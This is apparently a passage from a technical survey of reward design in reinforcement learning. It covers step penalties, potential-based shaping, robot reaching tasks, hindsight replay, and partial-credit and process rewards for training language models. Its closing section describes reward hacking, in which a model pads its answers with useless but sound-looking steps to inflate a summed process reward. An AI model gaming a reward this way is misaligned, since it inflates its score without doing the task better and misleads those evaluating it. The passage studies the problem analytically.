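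In the deep-learning tests, PPO agents learned from images in three MiniGrid tasks, with 30 runs for each reward and three tiers per task. The tiers depended on the distance to the goal in EmptyGrid, an open room, and in FourRooms, where the agent must find gaps in the walls. In DoorKey, they depended on whether the agent had picked up the key and opened the door. The tier rewards did better than both alternatives in all three tasks, although the shaped penalty was faster at first in FourRooms. Runs in FourRooms also varied widely with every reward.

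The low discount factor in these tests, 0.5, puts the plain step penalty at a disadvantage. With a penalty of 1 per step and +1 at the goal, an agent ten moves from the goal that wastes a move lowers its return by about 0.92 at γ = 0.99, but by only 0.003 at γ = 0.5. An agent with tier rewards only has to look ahead to the next tier. The advantage of tier rewards over a step penalty might therefore be much smaller at an ordinary discount factor.

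None of these tests compares rising rewards with equal rewards for the same subgoals. Tier rewards indicate which stage the agent has reached, and a plain step penalty doesn't, so faster learning could come from that information alone. The tests support marking the stages of a task, but they provide less evidence about whether the rewards have to rise.

Zhou and colleagues ran Q-learning 300 times on each of four small tasks, including a slippery chain of 90 states and a 9 × 9 grid, and counted the steps until the agent first reached the goal. The agent learned faster with more tiers, but more tiers also described its position more precisely, which may explain some of the improvement.

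Zhou and colleagues compared three, five, seven and nine tiers using PPO. More tiers helped in EmptyGrid, and seven or nine were clearly better than three or five in DoorKey. In FourRooms, five tiers were best, and performance got steadily worse with more. They attribute this decline to the rescaling of rewards to between −1 and 0, which makes the upper tiers hard to tell apart.

They describe the rescaled penalties as lying between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, but those values belong to a discount factor of 0.99. With the 0.5 they used, the penalties in the tier just below the goal are:

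| Number of tiers | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | −5 | −0.067 |
| 9 | −5 | −0.004 |

Errors in a network's estimates can hide a penalty as small as 0.004, so rescaling could still be part of the reason. But the rewards in EmptyGrid had the same problem, and extra tiers helped there.

The walls in FourRooms may also have affected the results. The tiers there were based on distance to the goal, ignoring walls, so an agent that has to move away from the goal to reach a gap may have to enter a lower tier. A single step in that tier brings a larger penalty than staying in the current tier for ever, so the best policy is then to stay behind the wall. Narrower tiers make this more likely. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

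### Dense rewards for progress and for irrelevant moves

The last two columns of the MysteryPath table relate to the third rule. The progress reward gave the agent 0.1 for each step forward along the part of the path it had confirmed. This raised RetNet's success from 0.16 to 0.75 and helped every agent with a memory. The agent without a memory gained nothing, because it could not remember the path.

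The revisit reward was designed to be just as frequent, but it was given for returning to familiar tiles. Each such move earned 0.1/128, or about 0.0008. Delaying the +1 at the goal by one step lowers its value by 0.005 at γ = 0.995, so putting off the goal to collect more revisits was never worthwhile. Success still fell to between 0.02 and 0.07 for the agents with a memory, well below what they achieved with the goal reward alone.

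The two dense rewards aren't perfectly matched, since a step of progress earned 128 times as much as a revisit. The revisit and goal rewards make a fairer comparison. Revisits could earn at most 0.1 over a whole episode, yet that was enough to keep agents on familiar tiles. As with the off-path penalty, the problem was a small, easily learned difference in reward that favoured not exploring. Rewarding revisits did much less harm in MemoryS13, where exploring is rewarded early, with GatedDeltaNet falling from 0.76 to 0.73 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.74.

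The exploration bonus E3B could partly replace a progress reward. With E3B and the plain goal reward, GatedDeltaNet reached 0.63, close to the 0.67 it reached with the progress reward, and RetNet reached 0.56. E3B also almost completely undid the damage from the revisit reward. But adding it to the progress reward lowered the average success of the five agents with a memory from 0.49 to 0.39, apparently because it drew them away from an already good signal.

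A third task shows that a relevant dense reward can also make little difference. In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order, and the first mistake ends the episode. One version gave a reward of 0.1 after each correct symbol, while the other gave the same total at the end. GRU and LSTM succeeded about 90% of the time in either version. To hold a 50% success rate, GRU needed 1.8 million steps with immediate rewards and 2.2 million with delayed rewards, while LSTM needed 1.2 million and 1.5 million. The other agents did equally badly in both versions. There is nothing to explore in this task, and the delayed version postpones each reward by at most nine steps.

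### Predicting when shaping helps

These results raise the question of whether a designer could predict a dense reward's effect before training. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposed a measure of difficulty that depends on the reward and is based on a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each with m episodes of random play, and picks the first action of the sequence with the highest average return.

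Let A be the number of actions, T the length of an episode and mₖ the number of random episodes needed to find the best policy at least half the time. The effective horizon H is

H = min over k of (k + log_A mₖ)

and the algorithm needs T²Aᴴ steps of training. Each extra unit of H therefore multiplies the training by the number of actions.

In a task with 20 steps, 3 possible actions at each step and only one correct sequence, suppose the only reward is for completing the whole sequence. Random play after a correct first action then succeeds on average once in 3¹⁹ attempts, or about 1.2 billion. The effective horizon is close to the full 20 steps. If each correct action instead earns 1 until the first mistake, a correct first action always returns at least 1 and a wrong one returns 0, so trying each action once is enough to identify the correct one.

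The effective horizon stays just as short if the agent receives the same total reward at the end of the episode. By this measure, the timing of the reward doesn't matter as long as partial success raises the return. This fits the similar results for immediate and delayed rewards in TinyReproduce, although Laidlaw and colleagues' theory covers only deterministic tasks and TinyReproduce's symbols are random.

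The measure also suggests why the off-path penalty was so harmful. In MysteryPath, random play rarely reaches the goal, so the actions with the highest average return are mostly those that avoid a fall. An agent that chooses actions by these averages stays where it is safe.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their measure, the effective horizon, on 155 deterministic versions of Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid mazes, for which they computed every state and transition. In 104 of them, the best policy was to take the action with the highest average return under random play. PPO solved 80 of these tasks but only 15 of the other 51. Among the tasks PPO solved, the amount of training predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount PPO needed, higher than for any earlier measure they tried.

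The effective horizon was much less successful at predicting the effect of shaping. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid mazes with potential-based shaping and compared the predicted change in training time with the real one. For PPO, the correlation was 0.48 for the effective horizon and 0.20 for an older measure that ignores all rewards beyond a certain number of steps. For a deep Q-network, the older measure did better, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.35 for the effective horizon.

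They describe these predictions as accurate, but the typical error was large. For PPO, the predicted change was off by a median factor of 2.4, compared with only 1.3 for measures that ignore rewards and so predict no change. For the deep Q-network, the factors were 12 and 1.9. So the effective horizon gives some idea of which shaped rewards help PPO most, but it exaggerates the effect. The factor of 1.3 also implies that shaping typically changed PPO's training time by only about 30% in these mazes.

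A designer can't use the effective horizon on a new task, because calculating it requires a complete table of the task. The concept is more useful for thinking about a dense reward. The designer can ask whether an agent that mostly acts at random would earn more after a good action than after a bad one.

### Raw scores and changes in score

Designers often have a rough idea of how good each state is, and they can reward the agent for being in a good state or for moving to a better one. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*. They prompted language models to rank pairs of consecutive states by how far the task had progressed, and trained a network on the rankings to score every state. They then rewarded PPO agents with either the score itself or the change in score since the previous state.

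One experiment tested several step penalties with each kind of reward in a maze called Lock, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. Many of the penalties prevented the agent from learning the task when the reward was the raw score, but the choice of penalty mattered much less when the reward was the change in score. The scores were learned from correct rankings, so the sensitivity did not come from a language model's mistakes. These results are based on only three runs per setting.

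Raw scores are harder to balance against a step penalty than changes in score. Suppose the scores rise from 0.2 at the start to 0.8 beside the goal. An agent rewarded with raw scores gets 0.8 for every step it waits beside the goal, so it gains by waiting unless the step penalty is above 0.8. Doubling the scores doubles the penalty needed. If the agent is rewarded for changes in score instead, waiting brings no reward, and even a small penalty makes it worthwhile to finish.

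The method still needs a small penalty or some discounting of the reward, because Lin and colleagues use the plain difference between scores, without the factor γ from the potential formula. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a score of 0.5 to 0.6 and back gains 0.1 and then loses 0.099 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.001. A penalty of just over 0.0005 per step removes this gain.

Wrong rankings remained a problem. In Lock, GPT-4 ranked 98% of the pairs correctly, Llama-3 70B 89%, Mixtral 65% and Llama-3 8B 54%. When Mixtral or Llama-3 8B ranked each pair only once, agents failed to learn with either kind of reward. Ranking each pair repeatedly helped, because contradictory answers give the two states similar scores, so moving between them changes the score very little. In a harder maze with two locked doors, simulated rankings that were only 60% correct led to nearly optimal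 policies when each pair was ranked ten times.

The errors in that simulation were random, so they tended to cancel out. A language model that makes the same mistake every time would give consistent but misleading scores, and asking again would not help. Still, Lin and colleagues found that five rankings per pair from Mixtral sped up learning in all four tasks they tried. In Hopper, however, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forwards, raw scores worked better than changes in score with the weaker language models. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, which asked the models to compare the robot's speed and led the weaker ones to favour going faster over moving forwards.

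## Robot control: a constant step penalty against distance-based rewards

A designer can usually measure the distance from a robot arm's fingertip to its target easily, whereas in a maze it can be hard to tell how far the agent is from the goal without solving the maze first. Many robotics researchers therefore use rewards based on distance. Vasan and colleagues compared such a reward with a constant −1 per step. The agent learned faster with the distance reward, but the −1 reward produced policies that reached the target two to three times as quickly.

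### Three versions of a reaching task

The simulated arm has two joints, moves in a plane and has to bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target. The agent observes the fingertip's position, its velocity and the vector to the target, and sets the torque at each joint. Vasan and colleagues specified the task in three ways:

| Version | Reward per step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it | after 1,000 steps |
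| Contact | 0, or +1 inside the target | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | when the fingertip is in the target and almost at rest |

The learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions. It trains a policy network and Q-networks together on stored experience, and gives the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random. All three versions used the same settings, including γ = 0.99, and each had 30 training runs.

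In the minimum-time version, the episode continues after a timeout. The program moves the arm to a new starting position, keeps the same target and subtracts a penalty for the time a reset would take on a real robot. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of −385.

After training, Vasan and colleagues tested every policy on 500 episodes of 5,000 steps. The minimum-time policies reached the target sooner and stayed inside it longer. They also did well when scored on the other versions' rewards. On the guiding reward, they matched the policies trained with that reward when the target was large and beat them when the target was small. The guiding and contact policies did badly on the minimum-time task because they struggled to bring the fingertip almost to rest.

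### Is the reward responsible?

With the small target, the agents trained on the distance reward scored lower on that reward than the agents trained with the constant step penalty, so they had missed a better policy. Their slow arrivals don't show that the distance reward favours slow arrival, because at least part of the problem was in the learning.

The contact version supports the same conclusion. Its episodes have a fixed length, so subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. The rewards become −1 per step outside the target and 0 inside. An agent that reaches the target and stays there then gets the same return as in the minimum-time version, which gives −1 per step until the episode ends. The two versions therefore reward almost the same behaviour, yet the contact agents learned a worse policy.

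One likely cause is that the agent gets more practice at reaching targets when episodes end on arrival. In 100,000 training steps, an agent with 1,000-step episodes sees only 100 targets, and once it can reach them it spends most of its time staying on them. If episodes end on arrival and the agent takes 50 steps to arrive, it sees 2,000 targets in the same number of steps. The stopping rule probably matters too, because it forces the minimum-time agent to learn to brake, and a fingertip that has come to rest is more likely to stay on the target.

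The reward could still have contributed through the initial value estimates. A new network's outputs are near zero, which is pessimistic under the guiding and contact rewards, where staying on the target forever is worth 100. Under −1 per step, the same outputs are optimistic, which may keep the agent looking for a quicker route after it has found a slow one. None of the three versions combines a distance reward with episodes that end at the target, which would help to separate these causes.

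Vasan and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on two real robot arms. The guiding reward depended on how much of the target appeared in the camera image and how central it was, and training episodes lasted only 150 steps. The minimum-time policies were still better, but only marginally faster. One would expect this if the very long episodes in simulation had held back the agents trained with the guiding reward, but the robots, the reward and the use of camera images also differed.

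Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the reward in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent aligns a crystal for X-ray experiments. It observes the pattern of spots the crystal scatters onto a detector and turns the crystal by up to ten degrees about each of two axes. The episode ends when a chosen symmetry axis is within five degrees of the beam. The agent trains on simulated patterns, and a robot arm then carries out the rotations on real crystals.

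Their dense reward pays for progress. If dₜ is the angle to the nearest target after t moves, the reward is

Rₜ = 100 (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀√t)

and reaching the target within 50 moves earns another 100. An agent that starts 40 degrees away and gains 10 degrees on its first move receives 25. The same gain on its fourth move earns only 12.5, so the reward favours early progress. It also can't be exploited by going back and forth, because an agent that retreats loses more than it later gets back for covering the same ground. The progress rewards in an episode can never total more than 100.

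Oppliger and colleagues compared this dense reward with a reward of −1 per move and the same 100 at the target. Over five runs on cubic crystals, the agent learned more slowly with the step penalty but performed equally well by the end of training. The penalty's advantage in final performance disappeared when both versions ended the same way. But the dense reward was also better designed than a raw distance, and it already encouraged speed.

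The study compared rewards only on cubic crystals, which are the easiest case for a step penalty. A cubic crystal has three equivalent axes that count as targets, while the study's hexagonal and tetragonal crystals have one, so an agent that turns the crystal at random succeeds more often with a cubic one.

### How often an untrained robot has to succeed

Vasan and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether an agent could learn from a reward of −1 per step. They let an untrained policy move at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it hit the target. In simulated reaching and in a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, agents tended to learn better when the untrained policy had made more hits. They judged ten hits to be enough for learning.

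The threshold of ten hits in 20,000 steps depends on how SAC learns. SAC updates its networks on random batches of 256 stored steps. At one hit per 2,000 steps, about one batch in eight contains a hit, and a full memory of 100,000 steps would hold about 50 hits. A different batch or memory size might need a different threshold.

The time limit affects how often random movements hit the target. A longer limit gives the agent more time to reach the target by chance, but also lets it spend longer in unhelpful areas. On the Franka arm, random movements hit the target about 13 times with limits of 3 or 6 seconds, but 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds. Vasan and colleagues recommend treating the limit as a setting to tune. Changing it doesn't alter the task in the minimum-time version, because an episode continues across timeouts, but it would in a task with fixed-length episodes.

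They then trained four robots from camera images, with five runs on each:

| Robot and task | Time limit | Chance hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Robot time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Franka arm, approach a bean bag | 3 s | 12.6 | 60,000 | 1.1 h |
| UR5 arm, reach a red blob on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 h |
| Create, drive to a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 h |
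| Vector, drive to its charger | 30 s | 11.0 | 160,000 | 4.4 h |

All four robots learned their tasks. The paper's summary says training took two to three hours. That is long enough to include resets for three of the robots, but the Vector needed 4.4 hours even excluding resets and charging. The Franka row gives the shortest of the three limits tried. At the Franka's control rate of 25 steps per second, 60,000 steps should take 40 minutes, so one of the paper's figures for it is probably wrong.

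Random movement achieves all of these robots' tasks fairly often. Judging by the time limits and hit counts, the UR5 succeeded by chance on roughly one attempt in ten and the Create on one in three or four. The results are good evidence that a step penalty can work on real hardware without measuring distance. They are weaker evidence on whether ten hits are necessary, since three of the robots had only one time limit each, and all three were above the ten-hit threshold.

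The importance of chance hits also limits how far the first rule can be relied on. In the Mountain Car experiments, sending the car back to the start made little difference under a step penalty, apparently because the penalty already made the agent explore. The time limit plays a similar role here, but it made a large difference even though every step carried a penalty of 1. This is probably because a deep Q-network with only a few actions can work through the untried ones, whereas an arm with continuous torques has too many possible actions to try them all.

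### Turning failures into successes

A robot that almost never succeeds by chance can still learn if the program counts some of its failures as successes. *Hindsight experience replay*, a method named after the paper that introduced it, does this by changing the goal after the episode. Suppose the robot should push a block to point B but pushes it to point A. The program stores both the original episode and a copy in which the goal was A, so the copy counts as a success. Because the agent receives the goal as part of its input, what it learns about reaching A can help it reach B.

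*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) tested reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulated arm that pushed, slid, or picked up and placed objects. Ordinary algorithms failed with a binary reward, but the same algorithms learned all three tasks when hindsight replay was added. The binary reward was a step penalty, since the agent got −1 whenever the object was more than 5 cm from its goal and 0 otherwise, according to *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017).

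The paper also tested shaped rewards together with hindsight replay, and they made performance worse. One of its NeurIPS reviewers found this interesting but wanted the same test on a task where shaping was known to work alone. Without that test, the result could mean that shaping and hindsight replay combine badly, or just that these shaped rewards were poor.

OpenAI's benchmark paper *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave a fuller comparison. It tested DDPG, an older algorithm for continuous actions, with and without hindsight replay, on both dense and sparse rewards. With hindsight replay, the agent did best on sparse rewards, though it could also learn from dense ones. Without hindsight replay, dense rewards were usually easier to learn from. One explanation in the paper is that returns are simpler to estimate under a sparse reward, because the network only has to distinguish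 successful states from failed ones, whereas under a dense reward it also has to predict distances accurately.

A later study of a robot reaching task, *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), used the same combination of DDPG and hindsight replay and found dense rewards better. In *RoboBallet* (2025), where several robot arms share a set of reaching tasks, hindsight replay did about as well as a carefully tuned shaped reward, and the researchers kept it because it was simpler. The finding that shaping does harm has therefore not held up as a general rule, but *RoboBallet* does support the weaker claim that a designer can sometimes do without a distance reward.

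Hindsight replay has trouble when the robot rarely touches the object. If the arm misses the block, the block ends where it started, and the copied episode shows a success that required no action. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) started some pick-and-place episodes from favourable positions. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* found that without these starts, hindsight replay alone always failed at that task.

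Romio (2026), in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, met the same difficulty with an agent that learns reusable sub-policies. In object manipulation, the agent succeeded less than 11% of the time with or without ordinary hindsight replay. Using two sets of substitute goals instead of one raised success to as much as 90%. All of these runs used sparse rewards, so they show how much success can rise with better relabelling, but not whether a dense reward would have worked better.

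### Learned potentials for doors, drawers and switches

Distance is a less obvious guide when a robot has to open a microwave or turn a knob. The gripper must first approach the handle and then move it, and a designer has to decide how much to reward each part. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) instead used a vision-language model to judge progress. Given two camera images and a one-sentence goal, the model picks the image closer to the goal. They trained a network on these answers to produce a score, scaled between 0 and 0.9, and used that score as a potential.

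The experiments compared four rewards on four tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and three in a simulated kitchen, using SAC with five runs per reward. The first was a sparse reward of 1 for every step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. The second was a hand-made dense reward that used exact positions. The third, from the earlier method RL-VLM-F, added the learned score itself to the sparse reward. The fourth used the score only as a potential.

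With the sparse reward, the result depended mainly on luck. When the agent reached the goal by chance, it soon learned the best policy, but in many runs it never reached the goal and the return stayed at zero throughout training. This is what one would expect from the count of chance hits.

The potential-based version learned faster than the sparse one on every task, though only slightly on two. On the button-pressing task, it reached the best policy sooner than the hand-made reward did. Müller and Kudenko explain that the hand-made reward doesn't follow the potential formula and can favour a worse policy. The hand-made reward stayed ahead on opening a drawer and a door, where the vision-language model's answers were no better than guessing. Adding the raw score instead of using it as a potential interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks.

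The quality of the answers varied widely:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Open microwave | 75.3% |
| Turn burner knob | 70.2% |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% |
| Press button | 59.4% |
| Open window | 54.7% |
| Open door | 48.5% |
| Open drawer | 47.7% |

Always choosing the same image would score 49.5%. In the Meta-World tasks, the model preferred whichever image came second at least 80% of the time. Its answers were more accurate in the kitchen than on the button and window tasks, but learning was slower and less reliable in the kitchen, so accuracy explains only part of the results. The kitchen robot has more joints to control and a harder search.

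To test the effect of accuracy separately, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave a fixed share of correct answers, and ran the door task 20 times at each accuracy level. The agent learned clearly faster when at least 60% of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, it at first did worse than an agent trained with the sparse reward, but later overtook that agent even when every answer was wrong.

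They suggest that shaping can improve exploration even when it points the wrong way. The size of the potentials may explain the improvement more specifically. At γ = 0.99, a step that leaves a potential of 0.45 unchanged earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.0045. This acts as a small step penalty, which makes a new network's near-zero outputs slightly optimistic. If this is the reason, part of the benefit does not depend on the vision-language model. An easy test would be to use the same potential in every state before the end.

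### Stage rewards and demonstrations

A designer can divide a longer manipulation task into stages, such as grasping a peg, lining it up and inserting it. In *SLOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared stage rewards with a reward for success alone. Their agents learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. When rewards are sparse, such agents have little basis for choosing between plans, because they predict zero reward for nearly all of them.

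The stage reward was the number of the current stage, from 1 to N, so it rose towards the goal as the second rule advises. Because the agent collects it on every step, it is safe only if the episode continues after success. DEMO³, an existing method built around such rewards, did much worse on the ManiSkill3 benchmark when it received only the reward for success. SLOPE, the new method, takes its potentials from the agent's own value estimates, which it deliberately makes slightly optimistic. With the success reward alone, SLOPE beat DEMO³ with stage rewards, and adding stage rewards improved SLOPE significantly. The stages therefore provided useful information that even a good shaping method had not recovered. Li and colleagues did not compare rising stage rewards with other values for the same stages, so we can't tell from these experiments how much the rise matters.

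On a real arm, Li and colleagues used only a reward for success, which a person gave by watching the robot. After 15,000 steps, about an hour of training, the success rates over 20 trials were:

| Method | Press a button | Push a cube | Grasp a cube |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAC | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| MoDem (demonstrations, no shaping) | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| DEMO³ | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| SLOPE | 100% | 65% | 65% |

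With so few trials, the difference in pushing (13 successes against 3) is much more convincing than the difference in grasping (13 against 7). The robots also had help from a person, who could take over the controls when the arm went wrong. SLOPE started from one demonstration each for pressing the button and pushing the cube, and ten for grasping.

In the main simulations, the demonstrations came from an agent trained on dense rewards with access to the full state. The peg-insertion task used 100 demonstrations. The sparse reward's success in those tests therefore depended partly on a dense reward that someone had already designed. Li and colleagues also ran SLOPE without demonstrations, and it still learned some sparse tasks on which the same planner without shaping scored almost nothing.

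General exploration bonuses were a less dependable substitute. On picking up and placing an object, bonuses for unfamiliar states or uncertain predictions improved on MoDem, some substantially. On peg insertion, all three bonuses made MoDem worse, while SLOPE reached about 90%. Inserting a peg takes precise movements, and most unfamiliar movements don't help.

Many robot policies now start from large pretrained models, which already succeed some of the time. *DenseReward* (2026) describes adding a learned progress signal to the success reward for one such policy, π₀, after it had been trained on demonstrations from the LIBERO manipulation benchmark. Further training with PPO gave results competitive with or better than those from the success reward alone. The gain may be unclear because a policy that often reaches the goal needs less help finding it.

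## Language-model training: partial credit, step scores and length penalties

Like a pretrained robot policy, a language model can often complete some tasks before reinforcement learning starts. Developers then use it to make the model succeed more often, usually on tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths problems or travel plans with fixed requirements.

### Steps and goals in text

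A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. If the model can use tools, such as a flight search, their results also become part of the state. The goal is a final answer that passes the check.

Researchers also work with larger steps, such as a line of a calculation or a turn in which an agent calls a tool and reads the result. A subgoal can be a correct intermediate calculation or a requirement that a plan meets. The discount factor is normally 1, so a reward for a correct answer doesn't favour short answers over long ones.

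Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and each answer i receives a total reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, its advantage is about +2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

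Subtracting 1 from every answer's reward also lowers the mean by 1, so the advantages stay the same. Multiplying every reward by 20 doesn't change them either. There is no table of optimistic values, and a penalty matters only if it is larger for some answers than for others. Standard GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a reward for one good step raises the probability of the whole answer, including its bad steps.

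### Partial credit for travel plans

In the TravelPlanner benchmark, an agent searches a database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and writes a travel plan. The plan succeeds if it follows every commonsense rule, such as not repeating a restaurant, and meets every hard constraint from the user, such as a budget. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares four rewards on this task, using the same training data and settings for each.

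Their dense reward adds five scores:

r = c + h + C + H + S

Here c is the share of commonsense rules that the plan meets, and h is the share of hard constraints. C is 1 if the plan meets all the commonsense rules, H is 1 if it meets all the hard constraints, and S is 1 if the whole plan succeeds. The semi-sparse reward is C + H + S, and the success-only reward is S. The staged version uses the dense reward for two passes through the training queries, the semi-sparse reward for two more, and the success-only reward for the last.

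All of these rewards, even the "dense" one, arrive at the end of the episode rather than at each step, so "partial credit" is a better name for the dense one. It can still help, because a plan that meets more requirements gets a higher return.

The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 1,198 successful examples from a larger model, then ran GRPO on 1,000 new queries. They tested the results on 1,000 travel queries and on seven sets of factual questions, where the agent could only search Wikipedia. The table gives the percentages of successful plans and correct answers:

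| Model and test | Before RL | Dense | Semi-sparse | Success only | Staged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B, travel plans | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 3B, travel plans | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 7B, travel plans | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |
| 1.5B, unseen questions | 11.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| 3B, unseen questions | 30.7 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| 7B, unseen questions | 41.9 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 38.7 | 41.1 |

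Every reward greatly improved the travel plans, and the choice of reward mattered much less. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from staged rewards, that the 7B model does best with the dense reward, and that rewarding success alone is not enough for long tasks. The last conclusion is too strong. Rewarding success alone never came first, but it beat the dense reward at 1.5B and the semi-sparse one at 7B. With 1,000 test queries, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 2 points, even without variation between training runs, and the table has only one figure for each setting. The 5.8-point advantage of dense over staged rewards at 7B is more convincing than the 1.1-point advantage of staged rewards over success alone at 1.5B.

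They also argue that very dense rewards make a model too specialised, because the 7B model's score on unseen questions fell from 41.9 to 36.7 with the dense reward. However, the score also fell to 38.7 when only success was rewarded, which is the sparsest reward, so density can't be the whole explanation.

In an earlier study, *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect of partial credit. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same benchmark, with five runs for each reward. The 8B model reached 39.9% with the dense reward, 27.1% with staging and 13.3% with the semi-sparse reward. When only success was rewarded, all five runs ended at 0%. The 32B model reached between 42.3% and 47.0% depending on the reward, and the differences were not statistically significant.

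Starting success rates could explain why a 1.5B model learned from success alone and an 8B model did not. The 1.5B model already succeeded 6.9% of the time after fine-tuning on examples, while Qwen3-8B started at zero. If all queries were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would include at least one success about 44% of the time at a 6.9% success rate, and about 5% of the time at 0.6%, where Qwen3-32B started. At a success rate of zero, rewarding only success never provides a signal. Real robots that learned from a constant step penalty likewise had to hit their targets by chance fairly often at the start.

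Partial credit may favour a policy that never fully succeeds if the model can't learn to meet every requirement. Zhu and colleagues say that all their rewards have the same best policy, which is true if the model can learn to meet them all. Suppose policy A succeeds on 30% of queries and writes an unreadable plan for the rest, while policy B never succeeds but always meets 90% of the requirements in each category. The dense reward averages 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for A and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for B, so training would favour B.

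Other ways of avoiding groups of failures mattered at least as much as the reward. With the staged reward, the 3B model in Wu and colleagues' study reached 49.9% when it trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard queries, but 25.9% when it trained on hard ones alone. At 1.5B, with the semi-sparse reward, a version of the algorithm that branches into extra attempts where the model is uncertain raised success from 30.1% to 37.5%, a larger gain than the difference between any two rewards at that size. But at 7B, with the dense reward, the same change lowered success from 62.8% to 58.3%.

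### Putting missing paragraphs in order

In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested partial credit on a task that needs no human labels. Their program removes between two and eight paragraphs from a long document and shuffles them, and the model must work out which paragraph belongs in each gap. The correct order earns 1 under both rewards tested. Any other answer that uses each paragraph exactly once earns 0 under the sparse reward and the fraction of paragraphs placed correctly under the partial-credit reward.

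A random order of eight paragraphs is completely correct once in 40,320 attempts. But on average it puts one paragraph in the right place, so its average reward under partial credit is 1/8. Some attempts score higher than others, so GRPO can compare them long before the model can solve the task.

Xiao and colleagues tested the trained models on RULER, a benchmark for handling long texts. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored about the same with either reward, but Qwen2.5-7B-1M did significantly worse with the sparse reward. They suggest that rare positive rewards made Qwen's training unstable. Both models started with two missing paragraphs and worked up to eight. A random order of two paragraphs is right half the time, so LLaMA may have succeeded often enough early on to learn without partial credit. RULER measured how well the training carried over to another task, so the results don't show which reward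 helped the models learn the ordering task faster.

### Scores for single reasoning steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward gives scores for the steps leading to it. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO and a reward of

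r = λ × (share of steps that match the worked solution) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the final answer is correct)

| Weight on steps (λ) | Correct final answers |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 53.8% |

Step scores alone beat the outcome reward by 10 points. The trend isn't smooth, because giving step scores a small weight did worse than giving them none. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but they report only one result for each weight, so it could also come from variation between training runs. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the final answer, so the step score partly rewards correct answers too.

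They also claim in their abstract that step scores improved the reasoning, but their measurements contradict this. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the solutions from the model trained on step scores were logically well formed, compared with 40% from the model trained on the outcome reward. Its solutions were also longer, and differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6. It did give more correct answers.

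Longer reasoning is a predictable side effect of some step scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as the sum of the step scores and warns that such rewards are easier to exploit if the designer specifies them badly. Suppose a scoring model gives 0.9 to each sound step and 0.1 to a mistake. A four-step answer can grow to ten steps if the model adds six sound but useless restatements:

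| Answer | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, 4 steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Correct, 10 steps | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| One mistake, 4 steps | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| One mistake, 10 steps | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

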